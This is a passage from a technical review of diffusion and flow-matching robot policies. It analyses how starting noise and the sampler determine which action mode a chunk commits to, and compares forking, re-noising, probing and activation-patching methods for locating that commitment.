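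On a real pick-and-place task, DSRL raised success from 2 in 10 trials to 9 in 10 after about 40 practice episodes. It also raised the success of π0, a large flow-based generalist policy, at switching on a toaster from 5 in 20 trials to 18 in 20. Neither policy changed, so the gains must come from the choice of starting noise.

Wagenmaker and colleagues measured reward and did not count modes. Their support for the claim that the choice of noise can steer a policy to a desired mode is a schematic drawing. They also note that different starting noises can lead to nearly the same action, and one variant of DSRL uses this to learn faster. The same happens in the worked example, where every start to the right of the dividing line ends at nearly the same action chunk.

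A simpler method needs no second network. Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, search for a single noise vector, which they call a golden ticket, that improves the policy when the sampler reuses it for every chunk. In a block-picking task on a real robot, the policy succeeded 80% of the time with fresh random noise and 98% of the time with the best ticket on 50 held-out episodes. With another ticket, it succeeded in only 2 of 50 attempts.

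Patil and colleagues ran 300 fixed noise vectors through one trained policy on Avoiding-M2, a version of the Avoiding task whose demonstrations follow two routes. Across these vectors, the policy produced both demonstrated routes and some others, including one with no support in the demonstrations. A DSRL version of the same policy, optimised for one of the two demonstrated routes, converged on that route.

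So choosing the starting noise can determine the robot's behaviour, at least in this policy. It is less clear how reliably this works, because Patil and colleagues show the rollouts but don't report how many took each route. Reusing one noise vector also lets it influence every action chunk in the episode. A route through the obstacles involves several forks, and a slight bias in the same direction at each could add up to a strong bias overall.

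### One network, three samplers

If the starting noise matters because the sampler is deterministic, its influence should disappear when the same network runs under DDPM. Wang (2026), in *Noise-Space Attribution and Control of Chunk-Boundary Artifact*, made this comparison on one Diffusion Policy checkpoint, though with a different outcome in mind. He studied the jolt that can occur when a robot switches from one chunk to the next. The measure is jerk,

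j_t = ‖ a_t − 2a_{t−1} + a_{t−2} ‖,

which is zero when the actions change at a constant rate. His main score, the boundary gap, is the average jerk over the first two steps at the switch minus the average over the steps that follow.

In each of eight fixed situations, Wang tried 12 random directions in noise space and kept the one where stepping forwards and stepping backwards gave the largest difference in jerk. He then moved the starting noise different distances both ways along this direction and correlated the signed distance with the result.

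| Sampler, same weights | Correlation with boundary gap | Correlation with jerk at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 0.114 | 0.052 |
| DDPM, variance of later steps set to zero | 0.114 | 0.052 |
| DDIM | 0.961 | 0.927 |

Wang measured jerk, and a chunk can join its predecessor smoothly or roughly on either side of the post, so the results don't directly show when the policy picks a side. They do show that a small change in the starting noise has an orderly effect on the finished actions under DDIM, while Wang could detect almost no such effect under DDPM. This difference is expected in theory, because DDPM replaces nearly all the original noise during denoising.

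The middle row is strange. With the later variance at zero, the sampler has no randomness left, so the starting noise determines the action again. Wang concludes that being deterministic isn't enough. He says DDPM's step-by-step updates still "remix and distort" the direction carried by the starting noise, even when they add no noise, but he did not test this explanation separately.

A deterministic sampler can be almost insensitive to its starting noise. Suppose the actions within a mode vary along some direction with a standard deviation of 0.3, and denoising starts at a signal share of 0.0001. An ideal DDIM sampler turns a shift of 1 in the starting noise along that direction into a shift of 0.3 in the action. DDPM becomes deterministic if the noise it adds at each step is removed, and it then turns the same shift into 0.0009, about 330 times less.

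But correlation does not depend on the size of a response, so a small, smooth effect would still give a correlation close to 1 unless the response reverses direction or is lost to rounding. It is also hard to see why removing a source of randomness would leave both averages unchanged to three decimal places. Perhaps the zero-variance setting did not take effect, and both rows describe the same sampler with the same random seeds. Running the sampler twice from the same start with different seeds would settle this, because a sampler without step noise must return identical chunks.

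### Removing the noise from DDPM

In other experiments, removing the step noise changed the results considerably. Clemente, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Steps Diffusion Policy for Robotic Manipulation via Genetic Denoising*, multiplied the noise at each DDPM step by a factor γ. (This γ has nothing to do with the distance in the second theorem.) On four tasks with a simulated robot hand and 100 denoising steps, the same networks performed as follows:

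| Sampler | Hammer | Relocate | Pen | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, full noise (γ = 1) | 68% | 69% | 88% | 87% |
| DDPM, no step noise (γ = 0) | 99% | 95% | 94% | 100% |
| DDIM | 70% | 38% | 50% | 83% |

The last two samplers behave very differently, even though both are deterministic. Clemente and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to clipping, which forces predicted actions back into the allowed range. With less noise, fewer values are clipped, so the network receives fewer noisy chunks unlike those it was trained on.

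They also expect less variety. They argue that with less noise, samples settle near the peak of a dominant mode, and that reducing both the noise and the number of steps biases the result towards modes closer to zero. They accept this for robots because a robot that always picks the same valid solution still succeeds. They illustrate the effect with a distorted, low-contrast face from an image model, but did not count modes in any robot task.

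The worked example supports the first prediction more strongly than one might expect. Without its noise term, a DDPM step from signal share ᾱ to ᾱ′ is

z′ = b·z + c·â, with b = √(ᾱ/ᾱ′) · (1−ᾱ′)/(1−ᾱ) and c = √ᾱ′ · (1−ᾱ/ᾱ′)/(1−ᾱ).

Suppose a fraction π of demonstrations goes right. The log-odds that a noisy chunk belongs to the right-hand mode are then

log( π/(1−π) ) + 2√ᾱ·D·z / (1−ᾱ).

When the log-odds are zero, the predicted action â is also zero, and the step leaves √ᾱ·z/(1−ᾱ) unchanged, so the log-odds stay at zero. Since z′ always increases with z, a chunk whose log-odds start positive or negative keeps that sign until the end of denoising. Each chunk therefore ends at whichever mode is more probable given its starting noise.

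The starting noise contains almost no information about the mode, so the policy nearly always ends up in the more common one. With D = 2, a starting signal share of 0.0001 and a 52–48 split in the demonstrations, 98% of starts go to the more common mode. At 55–45, practically all of them do. With an exact denoiser and fine steps, DDIM and ordinary DDPM would both preserve the demonstration splits.

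A sampler without step noise no longer reproduces the distribution of actions, so the matching-mass theorem does not apply to it. The starting noise still determines the mode, but the zones of noise that lead to each mode have the wrong sizes. A policy sampled this way could appear to have collapsed to one mode even though its network had learned both well.

The bias towards zero has a different cause. Clemente and colleagues' two-step sampler starts from pure noise at level 90 of 100, where a properly noised demonstration would already have a signal share of about 0.024. If two equally common modes lie at −1 and +3, about 56% of starts go to the one nearer zero. Starting at a signal share of 0.0001 reduces this to just over 50%, even with no step noise. Late starts also weaken the first bias, turning a 52–48 split into roughly 55–45.

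Clemente and colleagues' main proposal, genetic denoising, denoises several chunks in parallel. Before each step, it tends to keep the chunks that look most like training data and replaces the others with copies of these. It worked poorly with full step noise. They suspect that noise added late in denoising lets chunks jump between modes and that the selection then eliminates some modes, but they did not track jumps. In the worked example, jumps at a signal share of 0.9 are practically impossible, so their explanation would require modes much closer together than D = 2.

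### Chunks caught between two modes

Fresh noise can also keep a chunk from finishing between the modes. *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (Ashiq, Arora and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for mixtures of Gaussians. It finds that late in denoising, a sample first moves towards the line segment between its two nearest modes and then along it. Near the midpoint, the pulls from the two modes almost cancel. A DDIM sample there moves away from the midpoint at a rate proportional to its distance from it, so if the sample is close enough, denoising ends before it reaches either mode.

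In the notation of the worked example, the rate at which it moves away is proportional to

ᾱD²/(1−ᾱ) − 1.

This turns positive at ᾱ = 1/(1+D²), where the density splits into two peaks. For DDPM, Ashiq and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability of finishing near the midpoint. One part of the bound shrinks exponentially as the sampler adds more noise, and the other depends on how strongly the drift pushes samples outwards.

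The noise helps because it can move an undecided chunk toward a mode. With D = 2, suppose a chunk is at z = 0.001 when the signal share is 0.80. One DDIM step to 0.90, followed by a jump to the finished action, puts it at 0.24, close to the post. A DDPM step between the same two levels adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.24. A chunk displaced by one standard deviation has a predicted action of 1.9995, almost exactly on a mode. Chunks already near a mode lie around ±1.79, so the same noise has practically no effect on which mode they reach.

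In an ideal sampler, this rescue would hardly ever be necessary. Ashiq and colleagues assume an exact score and no numerical error, and they acknowledge that DDIM and DDPM then produce the same distribution, so exact DDIM cannot leave more samples between the modes than exact DDPM. Their analysis describes what happens to a sample already near the midpoint, and a trained network is likely to put more samples there than an exact sampler would.

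Their main experiment used such a network, trained on a mixture of 25 modes in two dimensions. DDIM left more samples between modes than DDPM at every number of steps they tried, so coarse steps do not explain the difference, and errors in the learned score are the more likely cause. When they started samples near a midpoint between modes with nine DDIM steps remaining, DDPM moved more of them away from it than DDIM did, and adding a few DDPM steps to DDIM also helped. They did not test robot policies, where an action chunk left between two valid ones could cause a collision.

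Under deterministic sampling, the starting noise therefore determines whether the policy goes left, goes right or outputs an invalid action in between. This may also have affected the DDIM baseline of Zhao and colleagues, which produced less varied actions and succeeded less often in simulation.

### Determined, readable and hard to overturn

The claim that the starting noise decides the mode is consistent with pictures of modes separating halfway through denoising. The two seem to conflict only if we confuse three properties of a noisy action chunk.

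The final mode is determined if any randomness left in the sampling cannot change it. Decodability is how accurately a particular observer can predict that mode from the noisy action chunk. Robustness is how large a disturbance must be to change the mode.

We can calculate all three for the Push-T example with 32 numbers and D = 2. We use a deliberately poor observer, who sees only one of the 32 numbers and guesses from its sign. The disturbance is a random shift along z with a standard deviation of 0.5, after which DDIM continues as usual.

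| Signal share ᾱ | Mode determined (DDIM) | Chunks at least 95% certain (DDPM) | Correct guesses from one number (DDIM) | Modes changed by the disturbance (DDIM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | none | 56% | 15% |
| 0.20 | all | 33% | 58% | 11% |
| 0.50 | all | 90% | 64% | 4% |
| 0.90 | all | all | 86% | under 0.1% |

Under DDIM, the mode is determined from the start, but this observer can barely guess it until late in denoising, and a moderate push can still change it for much of the process. An observer who saw all 32 numbers and knew the direction of z would guess correctly every time, even at the start, so decodability depends on the observer as well as the policy.

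Predicting the action from the noise is harder in practice, because the dividing line depends on the situation. In another experiment, Wang ran the same 16 noise vectors through a flow policy in 192 situations. The noise vector alone explained 1.4% of the variation in the boundary gap, the situation alone explained 59.1%, and the interaction between them explained 39.4%. The vector with the lowest gap overall was the best choice in only 3.1% of situations, below the 6.25% expected by chance. Someone who saw only the noise could predict very little, even though the noise and observation together determine each chunk in this policy.

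This result also concerns jerk, and modes may behave more consistently. Golden tickets work in starting states that the search never used, so some effects of a noise vector do carry over from one observation to another.

Ma and colleagues separate the sources, which makes the mode identifiable and robust from the start. At the strongest setting, they aim to place each source's centre 2.5 standard deviations from the midpoint. An observer who knew the direction of separation could then correctly identify the source of about 99% of starting samples before any denoising.

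How to interpret a classifier's accuracy also depends on the sampler. Under DDPM, even a perfect classifier could predict the final mode for only 84% of chunks at a signal share of 0.20, because noise added later determines the rest. Under DDIM, 84% accuracy would mean that the classifier had missed information already present in the chunk and the observation.

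## Locating commitment by forking or re-noising a sample

A researcher can estimate the mode probability of a partly denoised chunk by saving it and finishing the denoising many times with fresh noise. This is called forking because many chains branch off from the saved chunk.

### The forking procedure

For a policy with stochastic sampling, the procedure is as follows.

1. Choose an observation at a fork and hold the network's input fixed. Check that complete chunks generated from it fall into both modes.
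2. Run 50 chains from different starting noises. In each chain, save the noisy chunk at ten checkpoints, the first of which is the starting noise itself.
3. From every saved chunk, run the remaining denoising steps 20 times, with new random draws each time.
4. Label every finished chunk left, right or neither, using a rule written down beforehand.
5. For every saved chunk, compute the share of its 20 endings in each mode. Plot these shares against the denoising step or the signal share, with one point per chunk.
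6. Find the first checkpoint from which at least 95% of the chunks have a share of 95% or more in one mode, at that checkpoint and all later ones.

This makes 50 × 10 × 20 = 10,000 completions. With 100 denoising steps and evenly spaced checkpoints, an average completion takes 55 passes through the network, so the whole experiment needs about 550,000 passes and no robot movement. At the speed Chi and colleagues measured on their physical robots, roughly 0.01 seconds per pass, generating the chunks one at a time would take about an hour and a half, and generating them in batches would take much less.

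With M completions, the estimate of a mode probability q has a standard error of √(q(1−q)/M), or about 11 percentage points when q = 0.5 and M = 20. Twenty completions can't confirm that a chunk has passed the 95% threshold. Even if all 20 go right, the true probability could be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out anything below 95% takes 59 out of 59. A sensible compromise is to make 20 completions everywhere, then 100 new ones for the chunks close to the threshold, and to use only the new ones for the final estimate.

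The number of chains matters just as much. If 48 of 50 chunks have committed, the true share could be anywhere from about 86% to over 99%. In the worked example with D = 2, the share is 90% at step 50 and 95% at step 55, and 50 chains are too few to distinguish those two steps.

The plot has to show individual chunks because the average mode probability doesn't change during denoising. If half of all chunks finish on the right, the average probability of finishing there is 50% at pure noise, when every chunk could finish on either side, and it is still 50% at the end, when each chunk's probability is either 0% or 100%.

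Biroli and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how often two clones of a chunk end in the same class. This needs only two completions per chunk, so the same amount of compute covers many more chains. But the average agreement doesn't show how much commitment varies between chunks. Clones agree 82% of the time if every chunk has a 0.9 probability of ending in one of two modes, and also if 64% of chunks are fully committed and the rest are split 50–50. The second case seems closer to what theory predicts, since *The Information Dynamics of Generative Diffusion* describes a mixture of committed and ambiguous trajectories near a decision time.

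Agreement also needs a baseline, because two unrelated chunks from a policy that goes right 80% of the time will agree in 68% of cases. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* corrects for this by comparing clones with independent samples. It places speciation at the first step where the agreement curve crosses 0.55, with 95% confidence intervals around the curve. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the cloning test to discrete symbols, for balanced and unbalanced classes.

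*Interpreting the Synchronization Gap* (2026) describes a version for image generators that needs no class labels. Two copies start from the same latent (the noisy array) but receive opposite noise perturbations. They are coupled until a chosen step and then run independently, and a separate image network measures how similar the two finished images are. The estimated commitment time is the inflection point of a curve fitted to these similarities. For a robot, that point would fall in the middle of the transition, when many chunks could still switch sides. Similarity between finished chunks would also reflect differences in detail as well as the choice of side, since two different chunks can pass the post on the same side.

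### Forking a deterministic sampler

Under DDIM or flow matching, all 20 completions of a saved chunk are identical, so forking an undisturbed chunk gives no curve.

To get a curve, the researcher has to disturb the saved chunk before completing it, for example by

x′ = √(1−s²) · x + s · ξ,

where ξ is fresh Gaussian noise and s sets the size of the disturbance. The experiment then measures the chance that the chunk keeps its mode after a disturbance of that size. For the two equal modes with D = 2, the 95% criterion gives the following answers on the squared cosine schedule.

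| Disturbance s | Signal share at commitment | Step of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | before step 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 43 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 57 |
| 0.6 | 0.86 | 76 |

Every row uses the same policy, observation and chains, so a commitment step for a deterministic policy is meaningful only when reported with the size of the disturbance.

The disturbance also makes the chunk noisier. If x had a signal share of ᾱ, x′ looks like an ordinary noisy chunk with a share of (1−s²)·ᾱ. With s = 0.6, a chunk at 0.50 drops to 0.32. The sampler should therefore resume from the lower signal share, or the chunk will be noisier than the noise level given to the network. In the worked example, this mismatch does not change the side, but a trained network may respond badly to it.

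Another option is to finish denoising the saved chunk with DDPM, using the same network. This measures how ambiguous the noisy chunk is, but it adds noise that the robot's sampler never draws.

### The closest robot experiment

No robot study published by October 2026 appears to plot mode probability against denoising step. Sohal, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DIA*, came closest, while working on a different problem. They fine-tune diffusion policies by reinforcement learning, and earlier methods of this kind reward or penalise all the denoising steps of a chunk on the basis of the same score. DIA adds a critic, a network that predicts the future reward from a partly denoised chunk x_k in situation s:

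V_k(s, x_k) = E[ return | s, x_k ].

A step that raises this prediction gets more credit.

Sohal and colleagues tested whether the critic responds to the partly denoised chunk, using a version of the Avoiding task called Avoiding-M1. The policy originally passed the first obstacle on the right in all 50 test episodes. After seven fine-tuning updates it passed on the left in 24 of 50, and after nine updates in all 50. They took the policy after the seventh update, fixed one observation, and ran 400 denoising chains from the same latent. They sorted the finished chunks by how far they leaned to the side, split them at the median, and compared the critic's predictions for the two halves.

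| Position in the chain | Left half | Right half | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.048 | 0.727 | 0.320 |
| 4 | 0.861 | 0.299 | 0.563 |
| 6 | 0.713 | −0.070 | 0.782 |
| 8 | 0.455 | −0.335 | 0.789 |
| 10 | 0.716 | −0.278 | 0.994 |

The gap is zero at position 0 because all the chains share the same latent there. It then grows as the chains separate.

The policy uses 20 denoising steps on this task, and fine-tuning changed ten of them. The critic's positions run from 0 to 10, so position 0 is probably a chunk already halfway through denoising, not pure noise. On the squared cosine schedule, the signal share would be about 0.50 at position 0, 0.65 at position 2 and 0.79 at position 4.

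If that is right, the chains were still separating surprisingly late. With D = 2, the mode is at least 95% certain for 90% of chunks by a signal share of 0.50. But a chunk on this task contains only four actions, or eight numbers, and the arm can barely begin to turn in four robot steps. So D may well be 1 or less, and chunks with D = 1 meet the 95% criterion only at a signal share of 0.84, around position 5. The settings also keep the standard deviation of the noise added at each step from falling below 0.1, which could let chunks switch modes a little later than under ordinary DDPM.

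The gap can be converted into a mode probability if we assume that the return depends only on the side, that the critic is exact, and that the two halves are the two modes. The gap, as a fraction of its final value, would then equal 2φ − 1, where φ is the chance that two clones made at that position end on the same side. This would give 66% agreement at position 2, 78% at position 4 and 90% at position 8.

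None of the three assumptions is safe. A split at the median always produces two equal halves, even if all 400 chunks pass on the left and some just pass closer to the obstacle. The critic is also inexact. Each of its predictions is meant to be the average over everything that can still follow, so the mean prediction over all 400 chains should stay near 0.69. Instead it rises to 0.89 at position 2 and falls to 0.06 at position 8, a drift about as large as the gaps. A second critic, which scores only finished actions, puts the final gap at 0.364 instead of 0.994. The gap at position 2 is 32% of the final gap using 0.994, but 88% using 0.364.

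The policy was also in an unusual state, because the even split appeared while fine-tuning was changing its route. It had one mode at this obstacle before fine-tuning and one mode soon after. If the ten fine-tuned steps are the last ten, the first half of denoising was the same when the policy always went right and when it always went left. Retrained late steps can evidently override the earlier ones, but that doesn't show when an ordinary policy commits.

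Still, the experiment was nearly a forking study. Counting how many of the 400 finished chunks passed on each side would have estimated the shared latent's probability of ending in each mode to within about 2.5 percentage points. Repeating the experiment from latents saved later in denoising would have given the rest of the probability curve.

A second test by Sohal and colleagues supports choosing the observation carefully. They examined one successful episode of Square, a task where the robot fits a nut over a peg. Up to robot step 21, the critic's prediction changed during denoising by 11.9 on average and by as much as 30.7. From step 24 onwards, it changed by at most 1.2, and the first reward arrived at step 26. Forking a sample that late in the episode would have made little difference.

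### Adding noise to a finished action

The reverse test starts from a finished chunk. The researcher labels its mode, mixes it with noise as in training to reach a chosen signal share, then denoises it again and checks whether the mode has changed. Repeating this for many chunks at several signal shares gives a curve showing how often the mode changes at each share.

For an ideal network with DDPM, this is the cloning test in another form, so the rate of mode changes is 1 − φ. Under DDIM the test also works without a separate disturbance, because the noise level already sets the size. For D = 2 and equal modes, the predictions are:

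| Re-noised to signal share | Mode changes, DDPM | Mode changes, DDIM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 41% | 32% |
| 0.20 | 22% | 16% |
| 0.50 | 3% | 2% |
| 0.56 | 2% | 1% |

Re-noising 500 finished chunks once at each of ten noise levels takes 5,000 completions, half as many as the forking experiment, and gives a change rate of 22% a standard error of less than 2 percentage points. But re-noising gives only an average across chunks, so it can't show which ones were undecided.

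With a trained network, the two tests may disagree, because the noisy chunks its sampler passes through may not look like finished chunks with noise added. A disagreement would be a sign that the network's denoising doesn't exactly reverse the noising process.

The test can also start from a demonstration, which makes it useful for collapsed policies. For example, a researcher can add noise to a counterclockwise demonstration and have it denoised by a policy that always turns the block clockwise, like most of those that Zhang and colleagues trained. If the result stays counterclockwise at a signal share of 0.9 but turns clockwise at 0.5, the network still has a basin for the missing mode late in denoising, but its sampler never reaches it. If even light noise changes the direction, the network has probably lost the mode altogether.

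Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPrompt*, use re-noising on real robots, as a way for people to steer them. A person draws a path, marks a point or gives a rough direction, and a separate model turns this into a draft action chunk a. The robot's own policy then refines the draft from a denoising level γ:

z = (1−γ) · a + γ · ε.

At γ = 0 the robot executes the draft unchanged, and at γ = 1 the draft has no effect on the policy's output. The system raises γ from one chunk to the next, gradually returning control to the policy.

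Zou and colleagues measured how far the action moves at different denoising levels. In both diffusion and flow-matching policies, just a few denoising steps could move the action substantially, and at larger levels the final steps changed it very little.

The distance a sample moves is a poor substitute for checking whether it changed mode. The draft comes from another model and may not be a motion the policy would produce, so a large early movement may just be the policy turning it into a valid motion on the same side. In the worked example, with a deterministic flow and D = 2, re-noising almost never changes the mode at γ = 0.3, but does so in 2% of cases at 0.5, 20% at 0.7 and 41% at 0.9. This suggests that early movement at small γ is mostly refinement.

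The steering results don't show the noise level at which the policy commits either. The robot's motion followed the prompted direction in 97% to 100% of interventions, depending on the policy, but these figures combine all the noise levels that the schedule passed through. The task would suit a proper test because the robot puts bread into a pot or one of two toaster slots, and the training data contain 46 demonstrations of each option under the same instruction. Someone could re-noise action chunks that are already heading for one slot and count how often they end up heading for another.

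To make the transition smoother, Zou and colleagues also run the policy's denoising backwards from the draft to level γ, and then mix the noise they recover with fresh noise:

ε_mix = √(1−ρ²) · ε_rev + ρ · ε.

With ρ = 0, an exact sampler would retrace its path and return the draft, so the mode could not change at any level. Here ρ has the same role as s when forking a deterministic sampler, and a study that used this method to count mode changes would have to report ρ.

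### A model from 3D shape generation

*Meltdown* (Plattner, Paischer and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these methods on one model. It examines diffusion models that reconstruct a 3D surface from a sparse set of points. When the points on a sphere shift slightly, the output can break into more than a hundred pieces. Counting the pieces gives every output an objective label. The study is not evidence about robots, but its design would carry over well, with left and right as the labels.

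They first moved the points gradually from a set that gave a sphere to one that gave fragments, and ran 100 starting noises along the way. Every run gave a sphere at one end and fragments at the other, but both outcomes occurred in between. A robot study could look for conditions that allow both outcomes in the same way, for instance by sliding the block across its symmetry axis until the policy takes each action in some of the runs.

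Plattner and colleagues then followed 1,000 chains through eight denoising steps at one intermediate setting. They projected the noisy samples onto the line between the average sphere and the average fragmented shape, and applied Hartigan's dip test, which checks whether a distribution has more than one peak. The test showed no evidence of two peaks in the starting noise or after the first step, but did from the second step onwards. They number the steps down from 7, so they place this bifurcation at "step 5". The estimated energy landscape between the two outcomes also split from one valley into two at about that point.

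The most detailed part of the study uses activation patching, which copies one internal activation from a run with one outcome into a run with the other. Plattner and colleagues tried 4,864 copies for each starting noise. Within a block of the network, the only activation that turned fragments back into a clean sphere was the output, in the first denoising step, of a cross-attention layer, where the network takes in information about the points.

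The measured time of commitment in this model therefore depends on the test. The decisive activation acts in step 1, and the samples visibly separate after step 2. Copying the residual stream (the running total passed from block to block) at the block with the decisive activation still repaired the shape as late as step 6, but not in the last two steps. All these runs used DDIM, so the starting noise and the input had already determined each outcome before step 1.

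Copying the decisive activation in the other direction, from a failing run into a healthy one, did not break the sphere, so the activation can repair a failure but doesn't cause one by itself. A robot study should likewise patch in both directions, from runs that go left into runs that go right and vice versa.

Plattner and colleagues also injected noise at each of the eight steps, with s = 0.3 and s = 0.6 and six starting noises. None of the 96 runs recovered the sphere. They take this as support for a sharp boundary between the two outcomes that random noise can't push a sample across. But 24 runs on the same points with new starting noises also all produced fragments. A smaller disturbance partway through is unlikely to produce a sphere if a complete restart never does, so the result is little evidence of when the samples committed. Noise injection is a fair test of commitment only where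 complete resampling produces both modes.

The injection results seem to number the steps starting from the noisiest, the opposite of the main analysis. If so, the column marked as the bifurcation would be the sixth step instead of the second. The total of 0 recoveries in 96 doesn't depend on the numbering, because no column contains a recovery.

### What each method can establish

A linear probe is another common way of looking for a decision inside a network. It is a weighted sum of internal activations, trained to predict the final mode, and its accuracy at each denoising step shows how early the mode becomes readable. The four methods answer different questions:

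| Method | Can establish | Leaves open | Deterministic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forking | Whether the remaining noise can still change a given chunk's mode | Which activations carry the choice | Needs an added disturbance |
| Re-noising | How much noise a finished mode survives, on average | When the original chain settled | Works |
| Linear probe | Whether activations predict the mode | Whether the network uses that information | Works |
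| Activation patching | Which activations can change the mode, and at which steps | Whether ordinary sampling noise would change it | Works |

Forking and re-noising use only the network's inputs and outputs, so they can show when the policy commits to an action but can't explain the commitment. Under DDPM, forking also estimates the highest accuracy any probe could reach at a given step. If a probe reaches 70% at a step where forking puts the limit at 84%, the probe is failing to capture some of the available information about the mode.

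The shape study shows that a measure can predict failure without being the right thing to change to prevent it. The spectral entropy of the decisive activation, which measures how evenly its energy is spread over different directions, rose steadily as the input approached the point of failure, so it was a good warning sign. When Plattner and colleagues removed the 20 directions in which that activation differed most between healthy and failing runs, all 100 test runs recovered, but the entropy barely changed, from 1.639 to 1.613. A different edit lowered the entropy further, to 1.582, and no run recovered.

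Signals from a single chain take less compute but have a similar weakness. *Denoising Tells When to Replan* (2026) tracks how much a flow policy's estimate of the clean action varies over the denoising steps, and uses this to decide when the robot should generate a new chunk. A large variation does not necessarily mean that the policy chose between modes late. In the worked example, a DDIM chunk that starts at z = 0.5 has an estimate of 0.2 at a signal share of 0.01 and ends near 2, without ever changing sides.

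Patching can mislead because any large enough change to an activation may disrupt the outcome. Plattner and colleagues therefore compared their edit with four control edits of the same size, including random directions, plain shrinking and Gaussian noise. None of the 3,200 control runs recovered the sphere. An equivalent test in a robot policy would use the same starting noise with two nearly identical observations, one that leads left and one that leads right. It would have to show that copying an activation between them changes the side, while an equally large random change does not.

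## Choosing which denoising step to analyse or steer

A network that runs ten times to produce one action chunk has ten sets of activations. The choice of which set to use to explain or change the robot's route depends on what the researcher wants to find out.

### From measurement to a choice of steps

The following order guards against analysing a choice that the policy doesn't have, or one that it has already made.

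1. Fix an observation at a fork, and check that complete chunks from the checkpoint under study fall into both modes.
2. Record the sampler: whether it adds noise during denoising, and the signal share or flow time of the chunk that enters each pass.
3. Measure commitment by forking saved chunks, with an added disturbance if the sampler is deterministic.
4. Choose passes before, during and after the transition, and run the same analysis on all of them with the same starting noises.

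Step numbers are easy to misread without the flow time they correspond to. *ScaleVLA* (2026) runs flow time from 0 for noise to 1 for a clean action, while *MambaAct* (2026) runs it from 1 to 0, so a threshold at 0.33 in one is at 0.67 in the other. Activations are also computed from the action chunk that enters a step. With ten equal steps and flow time rising from 0 to 1, step 4 ends at 0.4, but its activations come from the chunk at 0.3.

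| Question | Passes to examine | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Why did this chunk go left? | From the starting noise to the end of the transition | Left and right runs from the same observation |
| How does the robot carry out the motion? | After commitment | Different chunks within one mode |
| What would change the route? | All of them, a few at a time | The same edit, at the same strength, in each group of passes |

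In both of these policies, the vision-language backbone runs once per chunk, and every denoising step reuses its output. Its activations are therefore not specific to any denoising step, and they are the same whether a run from a given observation goes left or right. They may help explain why the policy has two routes available, but not why a particular run took one rather than the other.

### A ten-step flow policy

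*MambaAct* describes ten uniform steps as a common choice for flow-matching policies. For the two equal modes with D = 2, the ideal network's prediction of the clean action at flow time τ is

â = D · tanh( τDz / (1−τ)² ),

and each step moves the chunk by 0.1 · (â − z) / (1−τ). The table follows a chunk that starts at z = 0.67, which is the median for chunks that go right. The log-odds measure how strongly the noisy chunk itself points to the right-hand mode, and a value of about 3 corresponds to 95% certainty.

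| Pass | Flow time at input | Signal share | Position z | Predicted action | Log-odds for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 1.23 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 1.81 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 2.00 | 6.9 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 1.09 | 2.00 | 16 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0.84 | 1.32 | 2.00 | 41 |
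| 9 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 1.55 | 2.00 | 124 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.77 | 2.00 | 638 |

The two-peak threshold, 1/(1+D), is one third here and lies between the chunks that steps 3 and 4 produce. A sensible first sweep would therefore compare passes 4 and 5 with an earlier pass (2) and a later one (8).

This is only a starting point, because the starting noise has already determined the route and the threshold marks only a visible separation. The threshold doesn't show how late a moderate disturbance can still change the route. For D = 2 and disturbances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the earlier predictions put commitment at flow times of about 0.44, 0.55 and 0.71, so the first pass to receive a committed chunk would be pass 6, 7 or 9 respectively. The separation will also come later if a trained network responds to the two modes more weakly than the ideal one, as Zhang and colleagues found on Push-T.

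The threshold also depends on D, falling at the end of step 5 for D = 1 and at the end of step 2 for D = 4. Long chunks can move it even earlier. In the 700-number chunks of π0.5, if every number differed between the modes by as much as in the Push-T example, D would be about 9 and the density would split during step 1. If only 50 of the numbers differed, D would be about 2.5 and the density would split during step 3. Ten steps are too few to resolve a split within step 1, so the researcher would have to rerun the policy with smaller steps and check that the same starting noises still lead to the same routes.

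With uneven spacing, the chunk reaches the same flow time at a different step number. If step n ends at (n/10)², the early steps are short and the chunk passes a flow time of one third during step 6. If it ends at 1 − (1−n/10)², the early steps are long and the chunk passes one third during step 2. *ScaleVLA* uses four steps. If they were equally spaced, the chunk would pass one third during the second step, leaving only two passes to examine beforehand, the first of them on pure noise. Logging flow times matters even more with a sampler that adapts its steps, such as that of *AdaVLA* (2026).

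### Probing the last pass, or the average of all of them

Probe accuracy is highest in the last pass, but in the worked example the input to that pass is already 99% signal. At that point, the observer who sees just one of the chunk's 32 numbers can name the route 99.9% of the time without using the network. A probe that reaches 100% in pass 10 has detected the mode long after it was chosen, and possibly only because the mode is already visible in the network's input. The researcher should train the same probe on the noisy chunk itself and report both accuracies at every pass.

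Averaging activations over all ten passes can also mix the signal for the chosen side with unrelated signals from other passes. Suppose one activation is zero in passes 1 and 2, then +1 for right-going chunks and −1 for left-going ones in passes 3 to 5. In passes 6 to 10 it instead tracks how sharply the hand turns, with a steady value within each chunk and a standard deviation of 1 across chunks. The average over ten passes is then ±0.3 for the side plus a turning term with a standard deviation of 0.5. A probe on the average identifies the side only Φ(0.6) ≈ 73% of the time, although a probe on any one of passes 3 to 5 would identify it perfectly. An edit along the averaged direction would also change how sharply the hand turns, and the researcher might mistake that for an effect on the route.

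### Null results from late edits

This kind of policy carries only the noisy action chunk from one denoising pass to the next. The network recomputes its activations in each pass, so editing them in one pass can affect later passes only by changing the chunk.

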